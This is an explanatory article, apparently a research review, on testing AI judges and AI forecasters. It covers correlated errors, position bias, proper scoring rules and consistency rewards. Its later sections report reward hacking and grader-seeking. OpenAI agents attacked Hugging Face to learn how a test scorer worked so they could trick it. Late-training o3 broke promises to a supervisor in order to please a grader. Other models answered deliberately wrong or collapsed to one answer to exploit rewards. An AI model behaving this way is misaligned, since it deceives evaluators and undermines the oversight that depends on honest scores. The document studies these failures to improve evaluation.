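
Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, also gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar mistakes too, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, design. Agreement between the best models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it looks.

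These errors distort scores when one model marks another. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60% correctly, all of them questions the judge also gets right. On the 20% that the judge gets wrong, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge marks those answers, 12% of the total, as correct, so the weaker model appears to score 72%. In real data, Kim and Garg's group found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the correct answer as wrong.

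The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't give the correlation between today's AI forecasters. If models' mistakes have continued to become more similar as models improve, that correlation is higher now. Reciprocal scoring would then be especially misleading. Two models that share a false premise might both give an 80% chance to an event whose real chance is 30%. They would get perfect scores for predicting each other, while a better forecaster that gave 30% would get a penalty of 0.25.

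Measuring the correlation between models' errors requires questions with known answers. The researchers recommend using these questions to correct the error rates for each pair of judge and model, because a judge may grade one model much more leniently than another.

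## How should AI judges be tested for accuracy and consistency?

AI judges mostly either score one piece of work at a time, such as giving an essay 7 out of 10, or compare two answers and choose the better one. Comparing is often easier because the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the result doesn't show whether both answers are bad.

On either task, evaluators need trusted labels to check a judge's accuracy but not its consistency.

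### When the labels are opinions

The meaning of accuracy depends on where the labels come from. JudgeBench's labels are objectively correct, while MT-Bench's labels record which of two chatbot answers a human expert preferred, across 2,391 comparisons. When Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on both, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench scores were so close that a small change could move a judge several places, but a judge can clearly be decent at predicting people's preferences and still be poor at recognising correct answers.

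Human labels also contain mistakes. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, the experts and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with these experts only 90% of the time. But if confident writing sways both the experts and the judge, they will agree more than 82% of the time without either being more accurate.

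When an AI judge gives marks, many evaluators report the correlation between its marks and a human's. The law professor Eric Posner found a "very high correlation" between his grades for a contracts exam and ChatGPT's, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* A correlation shows whether two markers put the exams in a similar order, but it doesn't change if one of them adds ten points to every mark, so evaluators should also report the average difference between their marks. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a study that found such a difference.

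### Agreement by chance

If an examiner and an AI judge mark the same 100 essays and each passes most of them, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

| | Examiner passes | Examiner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 essays. But each of them passes 80% of the essays, so if the judge had chosen its passes at random, they would both have passed 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both failed 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

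kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A judge that passed every essay would also agree with the examiner on 80 of them, but its kappa would be zero.

On MT-Bench, Norman's group found that the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the researchers' explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie), so chance agreement is about one third, and 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.77. The published agreement rates leave out comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so most of the gap probably comes from judges handling ties badly.

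### Repeating the question and swapping the answers

The simplest consistency test is to ask a judge the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. Their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average and 56% on the worst task.

Test results depend heavily on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Evaluators should test a judge at the temperature they will use.

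A second test swaps the order of the two answers. A good judge should still choose the same answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* report much higher failure rates than Norman's group does, partly because they use different models and material.

| Source | Material | Judge | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
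| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | median of 16 judges | 9% |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench | median of 16 judges | 17% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) | 1,120 pairs of answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | the same pairs | Qwen 3 4B | 44.4% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | the same pairs | Llama 3 8B | 76.2% |
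| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) | one set of long answers | GPT-5.2 | 55.6% |

Choosing between two answers by coin toss would change the verdict half the time, so GPT-5.2 was slightly less stable than a coin toss on those long answers. Harder material doesn't make every judge less stable, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman's group switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so they might do better in normal use.

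A changed verdict can come from noise or from a preference for one position. An evaluator can tell them apart by showing the judge every pair in both orders and counting how often it chooses the first position. A judge with no preference should do so about half the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives an extreme example from comparisons of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one.

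A model's position preference seems to vary from one test to another. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was within about 4 percentage points of an even split. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second position in the *BayesJudge* comparisons, but it favoured the first on 72% of Yagubyan's tasks. Evaluators therefore need to test position bias on their own material rather than rely on a published figure for the same model.

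### Rewording

A judge's verdict also shouldn't depend on the wording of the instructions. An evaluator could ask "Which answer is better?" and later "Which answer is worse?", and check that the judge names different answers. Norman's group used a single template for all of its roughly 541,000 judgments, so its results might change with a different one.

The evaluator can also reword the material. Fluri and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small language model trained to predict whether cases from the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. The model is long out of date, but the result shows that random rewording can miss serious weaknesses.

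### Cycles

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its verdicts can't all be right, because no ranking of the three answers fits them. Noise alone can cause such cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge gets each comparison right with probability *p*, independently. A cycle occurs if it gets only the comparison of A with C wrong, or gets only that one right:

*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)

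A judge that is right 90% of the time will produce cycles in 9% of triples, and one that guesses will produce them in 25%.

Cycle tests may add little to order tests. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that judges that often changed their verdicts when two texts swapped places also tended to compare three texts in ways that didn't fit any ranking (correlation 0.93). Both problems mostly reflect indecision about texts of similar quality.

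That also explains why order tests can be a poor guide to accuracy. Changing a verdict on two nearly equal texts does little harm to the final ranking. On one dataset in the same study, two GPT models changed their verdicts about equally often, but the smaller model's ranking was significantly closer to the human ranking. An evaluator would learn more by counting changed verdicts separately for pairs that clearly differ in quality.

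### When the steadier judge is worse

Suppose one judge is right on 80% of cases and never changes its answer. A second judge has a 75% chance of being right each time it reads a case, independent of its other readings. The first judge passes every repeat test, while two readings by the second agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The first judge is also more accurate on a single reading.

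But if the second judge reads each case five times and the majority decides, it is right whenever at least three readings are right:

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

Here, 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to get exactly three and exactly four of the five readings right. Taking a majority vote on verdicts, like averaging marks, reduces noise but does not reduce bias.

| Readings per case | Steady judge | Variable judge |
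|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% |
| 11 | 80% | 97% |

The calculation assumes that the second judge has the same 75% chance of being right on every case and that its errors on different readings are unrelated. In practice, some cases are harder than others, and judges tend to repeat their mistakes on the hard ones. Suppose instead that the judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the cases, but only 15% of the time on the rest. It is still right on 75% of single readings, but a majority vote of five readings is right only 80% of the time, because voting makes the judge wrong even more often on the hard cases. More readings won't help, because they can't correct the cases on which the judge is usually wrong.

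Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needed 11 readings, on average, to match the majority of all 50 readings with 95% probability. This is a useful guide to how many readings produce a stable verdict, but not a correct one, because the judge's majority may be wrong. Using several models can help, but only if they don't share the same mistakes.

### Biases that consistency tests miss

A judge that always chooses the longer answer would score perfectly on most of these tests. It would repeat its verdicts, ignore the order of the answers, and never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because any set of answers can be ranked by length.

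Length bias was a serious concern with earlier judges, but Norman's group found almost none in its 21 models. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. However, this measure doesn't account for quality. If the longer answers in a test are usually better, a fair judge should favour them, and a correlation near zero could mean that the judge undervalues them. A better test would use pairs of answers that differ in length but that human experts consider equally good.

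Judges may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

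When an AI judge rates its own work above others' work, it is hard to show that the judge is biased, because its work may be better. An independent standard helps settle this. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standards it expects of human work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. A model that rates its own output above an employee's work on such tasks is therefore probably biased.

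*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart for a task on which a human designer produced a clear one. If the model compared the two charts and chose its own every time, regardless of the order in which they were shown, it would appear perfectly consistent despite choosing the worse chart.

### Correcting a judge's error rates

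A small labelled sample can correct the judge's overall results. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are correct. Let *c* be that share, *t* the proportion of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the proportion of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of all answers that it accepts is then

*a* = *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*

which can be rearranged to give

*c* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

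Suppose human experts label 100 answers correct and 100 wrong, and the judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. If it then accepts 66% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, the estimated share that are correct is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because 200 labels give only rough estimates of *t* and *f*. In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points. If the experts had labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points, so using a judge this inaccurate makes the estimate less precise. If the judge had accepted 97% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the margin would have been about 3 points.

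Reusing the same error rates for many chatbots would reduce the amount of labelling needed, but it is risky. As the evidence on correlated errors showed, a judge may accept more wrong answers from models that make the same mistakes it does. The labelled answers should therefore come from the chatbot under test. The correction also can't identify which individual verdicts are wrong, so it is useful for comparing chatbots but not for deciding whether one student passes. If the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, *t* − *f* is zero and its verdicts give no information about the chatbot's accuracy.

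### AI judges in court

Legal decisions are hard to test for accuracy or consistency because people disagree about the right verdicts and about which facts should affect them. Fluri and colleagues' 2023 bail test avoids much of this disagreement because it relies only on the rule that a worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war-crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

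Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students responded in the same way, while professional judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. The human results are less certain than the model's because there were only about eight judges for each version.

Posner described a second experiment in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

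There is a good case for preferring the models here. Uniform decisions treat similar people alike and let them predict what a court will do, and getting the facts right is clearly desirable. Human inconsistency also often lacks a good reason. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the order of the evidence can influence even professional judges.

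Posner is less convinced. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students may be unqualified for other reasons, such as inexperience. A stronger objection is that lawmakers can't foresee every case, so a judge who always follows the rule will sometimes reach a result they would reject. Departing from the rule may then be good judgment, even though it would count as an error in an experiment that measures compliance with the rule.

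Whether GPT-4o was more accurate than the federal judges depends on which labels are trusted, so more data of the same kind won't settle the question. GPT-4o was more accurate if the trusted labels are what precedent requires, but less accurate if they are the decisions of experienced judges. A consistency test also requires someone to decide first whether sympathy is allowed to matter, because a judge who is always more lenient towards sympathetic defendants applies a rule just as uniformly as one who never is.

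Evaluators can still test how a judge uses its discretion. If a judge reduces a sentence because the defendant was young and acted under threat, it should do the same for another defendant who differs only in name or nationality. This test works for strict and merciful judges, whether human or machine.

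## Can a system game an accuracy score?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, provided that it cares only about that score and can't affect which questions count, how they turn out, or how the evaluator settles them. If any of these conditions fails, a forecaster can often gain by being dishonest or unhelpful. Most of the evidence for this is mathematical, and a proof that some behaviour would benefit a forecaster doesn't show that any AI forecaster has behaved that way.

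### Prizes for the best score

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 100% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 60%, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

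A forecaster who reported 61% would win just as often against nine honest rivals. But the rivals can reason the same way, and each has a motive to go a little higher than the others. Once several have reached 100%, another does better to say 0%. In one stable outcome, six forecasters say 100% and four say 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and none can improve it by switching. Every individual forecast is useless, although their average is still 60%.

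Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their proper score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

Some people do play to win in this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science platform Kaggle. Landgraf modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

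The incentive to distort answers is strongest when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster that knew the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions and competed with 30 others. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it was honest and 17.3% when it distorted two answers. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less. This kind of gambling is probably a minor problem on AI benchmarks, which usually have hundreds of questions. A developer can still enter many contests and publicise only the best results.

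### Contests that reward honesty

Paying every forecaster according to its own score would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but organisers often want to award a single prize. Witkowski's group proved that if the organiser chooses the winner without randomness, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but the contest has only finitely many possible results, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones.

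Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters and one question,

chance of winning = 1/*n* + (others' average Brier score − own Brier score)/*n*

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by reporting honestly, which minimises its own expected Brier score. In the example with ten forecasters, each has a 10% chance of winning when all report honestly. A forecaster that reports 100% lowers its chance to 8.4%, because its expected score is 0.40 while the others' is 0.24.

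The drawback of the lottery is that the best forecaster usually doesn't win. With *n* forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so a perfect forecaster with nine rivals who are completely wrong would win only 20% of the time. The lottery also requires a score with a worst possible value, which rules out the logarithmic score.

With many questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose one of ten forecasters has a Brier score 0.05 better than the other nine, a far larger gap than those between today's top AI systems. It will win 10.5% of the lotteries, and each rival will win about 9.9%. The organiser needs roughly 25,000 questions to be 97.5% sure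 that it finishes ahead of even one particular rival.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes a method that needs fewer questions, but under which honesty is only approximately the best strategy. The number of questions grows in proportion to log(*n*)/ε², where *n* is the number of contestants and ε is how far the winner's accuracy may fall short of the best contestant's. Adding contestants therefore raises this number only slightly, but halving ε quadruples it.

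### Choosing which questions to answer

A forecaster that reports honestly can still improve its average Brier score by skipping hard questions, because even a forecaster that knows the exact probabilities will on average score worse on coin flips than on rare events. If half the events on a list are coin flips and the rest each have a 5% chance of happening, forecasting only the rare events improves its expected average from about 0.149 to 0.0475.

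Sempere and Lawsen worked out which questions such a forecaster should skip. If its average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), then any question with a true probability between *p* and 1 − *p* will worsen that average in expectation, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. A forecaster with an average of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen its average whatever the outcome, because the penalty would be more than 0.3², or 0.09.

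Some platforms use relative scores, which subtract the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's. This removes most of the reward for choosing easy questions, since the crowd does well on them too. But relative scores can discourage forecasters from making small corrections. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, forecasting 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. A forecaster that usually beats the crowd by 0.05 would worsen its average by answering.

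Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them solves that problem, but it can reward forecasters who know nothing. Suppose half the crowd says 40% and the other half says 80%, and a newcomer copies the average, 60%. If the event happens, the newcomer's penalty is 0.16, while the crowd members' average penalty is 0.20. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.40. The newcomer gains 0.04 either way. The platform can prevent this by comparing each forecaster's score with the score of the crowd's average forecast, which would give the copier a relative score of zero. Sempere and Lawsen also point out that someone could make terrible forecasts from fake accounts to improve their real account's relative score.

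The simplest remedy is to make every forecaster answer every question, or to fill gaps with the crowd's forecast. Requiring an answer to every question is much easier with AI forecasters than with people, because extra forecasts take little compute.

### Choosing when to answer

A forecaster can improve its average score in the same way by waiting until the outcome is nearly certain. An evaluator can prevent this by collecting all the forecasts at the same time. Alternatively, it can score forecasters relative to the crowd on every day that the question is open and give them zero for days when they had no forecast, so those who wait lose the chance to beat the crowd early on.

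This kind of time weighting can create a new problem. When Sempere and Lawsen examined Good Judgment Open, the platform averaged scores over the time until a question closed, even if that was much earlier than planned. They imagine an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves "no".

Suppose a forecaster says *p* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. Leaving out the crowd's score, which the forecaster can't change, the expected score is

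0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is 74%, although the honest forecast is 10%. If the platform instead divided by the question's planned length, both terms would include the factor 2/52, and the best report would be 10%.

The distortion can be even larger for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later, the best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

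Real forecasts on the platform showed a similar pattern on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The early probabilities were too high, as expected from the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this deliberately, and one question is weak evidence. But forecasters can adapt to a flawed score without understanding the flaw, and so could an AI forecaster trained on one. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper score.

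### Forecasts that change the outcome

Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. A forecast that affects the event it predicts is called performative. For example, if a newspaper's AI predicts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money and cause one.

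Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% if the AI forecasts 0%, and rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the forecast. The only honest forecast is 60%, because no other forecast matches the chance of a run after readers have seen it.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
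| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The AI gets its best expected score by forecasting 100%, which is 20 points too high and makes the run more likely. If *p* is the forecast and *q* is the real chance of a run, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first term. Here the AI can also reduce the second by pushing the run closer to certainty, which lowers the score by more than the 20-point error raises it.

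Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards dishonest reports in some situations. Under fairly general assumptions, the report with the highest expected score is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

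The size of the distortion depends on how much the forecast influences the event. For the Brier score and a yes–no event, the paper's bound implies that the best-scoring report can differ from the real chance by at most the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the example the influence is 0.5, so a report of 100% could be off by up to 25 points. If the influence were 0.2 and the honest report were still 60%, the best-scoring report would be 63.3% and the real chance 60.7%.

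For yes–no events, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to honesty as the evaluator likes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even for yes–no events, the rule has to penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers another solution for yes–no events, using a model that includes audits of the forecaster.

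Changing the training method may work better. The developer can repeatedly adjust the forecast to match the chance that the previous forecast produced, without rewarding the AI for changing that chance. In the bank example, a first forecast of 100% leads to an 80% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 80%. The following forecasts are 70% and 65%, and they gradually approach the honest 60%.

Honest forecasts can still be harmful. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all honest, because each produces exactly the chance it states. The Brier score rewards 10% and 90% equally, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid the 90% forecast, which makes a run likely.

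These results come from proofs and simulations, and none involves an AI forecaster that manipulated a real event. The problem can't arise on a benchmark if nobody acts on the forecasts before the questions resolve.

### What does training on a proper score produce?

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but training may not produce a model that makes them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment in which each language model was trained on yes–no questions about news events, with a different strictly proper score as its reward. All five scores give the same incentive to be honest, but the models performed differently. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score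 and the lowest calibration error.

There is direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit a reward based on a proper score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer plus a proper score for the confidence. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, and it honestly reports *q*. Its expected reward is then

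with the Brier score: *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*²

with the logarithmic score: *q* + *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*)

The model could instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report 0% confidence, for a reward of exactly zero. With the Brier score, trying to answer correctly is always better, because the expected reward is *q*², which is positive, where *q* is the model's chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for trying is negative when *q* is below about 65%, so the model does better by being deliberately wrong. The logarithmic score is still proper, but the model can choose which answer its confidence is scored on, much as a human forecaster can choose easy questions.

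The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B to guess which of five options would come up next in a random sequence, after seeing at most five draws. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. With the Brier reward, it gave valid answers and was right 34.4% of the time.

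However, the instructions told the model that it could give the invalid answer if it was really unsure, so it didn't have to discover the trick. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model trained with the logarithmic reward didn't use the trick, and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the one trained with the Brier reward. Whether a model learns to act on the incentive seems to depend on the task.

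### Seeking out the grader

The leaks that Paleka and colleagues found in backtests are mostly accidental. A system that deliberately looks for the answers, or for how the evaluator will grade it, is a different problem, because it may look for another leak when one is closed.

Some AI agents have tried to game scores outside forecasting. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, their most common stated reason was to learn how a cybersecurity test's scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to an investigation for the evaluator METR (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

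Training may encourage this focus on the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish.

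| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. A similar trend appeared when the conflict was only about coding style, such as single or double quotes. Averaged over 14 tests, the models increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and even EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

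The study covers a single training run without safety training, and mostly short coding tasks. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The study therefore doesn't show that AI forecasters try to please their graders.

If a forecaster learned to predict the grader's answer instead of the true one, its accuracy score might not reveal this, because the two answers are usually the same. As with mistaken resolutions, the distinction would matter when the grader's errors are predictable. Suppose a type of event happens 30% of the time, but an automated grader records "yes" in half of all cases. A forecaster that predicts 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.29, while one that has learned the grader's error pattern predicts 50% and gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.25.

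Learning to please a grader could also affect forecasts on questions nobody will grade. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to do this may not behave as its developers intend when there is no grader. If so, a system's good record on questions that resolve within months would be weaker evidence about its forecasts for the distant future.

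## Can a system game a consistency score?

A system can game a consistency score more easily than an accuracy score. A forecaster has to know something about the world to keep getting a good Brier score, but it can give consistent answers without knowing anything. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to answer consistently.

### Perfect scores without knowledge

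A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use, including the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the and/or rule, because 50% + 50% = 50% + 50%. It fails the conditional-probability rule and the three-event version of that rule. It also fails a rule that splits "A or B" into "A" and "B but not A", because 50% isn't 50% + 50%. Asked about three rival outcomes, it is inconsistent again, because its answers add up to 150%.

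Paleka's group expects that passing many different checks will be hard without a consistent model of the world, but that model doesn't have to match the real world. A forecaster can invent one complete future, then give 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. These answers pass every coherence check because they come from a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome. They also stay the same when someone repeats or rewords a question. On questions that are really coin flips, half of the answers will be wrong on average, for an expected Brier score of 0.5, which is twice as bad as always saying 50%.

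A more cautious forecaster could stay consistent by treating unrelated questions as independent coin flips, giving 50% to A, 25% to "A and B" and 75% to "A or B". It would need to understand how the questions are logically connected, but would need no information about the events. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy all the axioms of rational choice with arbitrary beliefs and goals, so he recommends using his tests alongside other measures.

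### Recognising the checks

A more capable system could forecast ordinary questions sensibly and handle the consistency checks separately, for example by answering negated questions with the subtraction trick described earlier. If it gives an event a 70% chance, it gives the negation 30% and passes the check, even if the event's real chance is 40%.

This is not dishonest, and a careful person would do the same subtraction. But the check is useful only if the two answers are separate estimates, because when the system calculates one from the other, their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

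Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. Models can make related answers consistent when they see the questions together, which is why asking about all the events in one prompt nearly eliminated incoherence in the stock-return tests. Developers can also build the consistency calculation into a system, as Paleka and colleagues did with ArbitrageForecaster. It became more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. None of these studies shows a model learning by itself to recognize a question from a consistency test and treat it differently. This could still happen, and it is more likely if developers use the checks as a training reward.

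### Rewarding the majority answer

Several groups have trained models with consistency as the only reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, in place of an answer key. They then used reinforcement learning to reward every attempt that reached that answer and make such attempts more likely.

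The method worked well at first. With each of three training sets, the model's accuracy on competition problems outside its training data roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the sets, that peak was about as high as with training on correct answers. With DAPO, the hardest set, the model reached 75% of the final performance that training on correct answers produced.

Accuracy on DAPO peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

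*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains the early gains. If the model gives the majority answer to a problem with probability *p*, each update moves that probability towards

new *p* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on the training settings. If *k* is 2.7 and the model reaches this target each time, a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates go only part of the way. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

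Suppose a model's most common answer is correct on 60 of 100 problems, and the model gives that answer 40% of the time. On the other 40 problems, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 36%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it now gives a wrong answer every time on the other 40 problems.

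The paper's experiments fit this explanation. The researchers trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's original answer, right or wrong. It corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong.

### Why does the model collapse?

Greater confidence in the original answers doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. The number of training problems seems to matter. In the same paper, a model trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but one trained on 512 or more consistently learned to exploit the reward. Better settings delayed the collapse, but only to about 1,000 steps at most.

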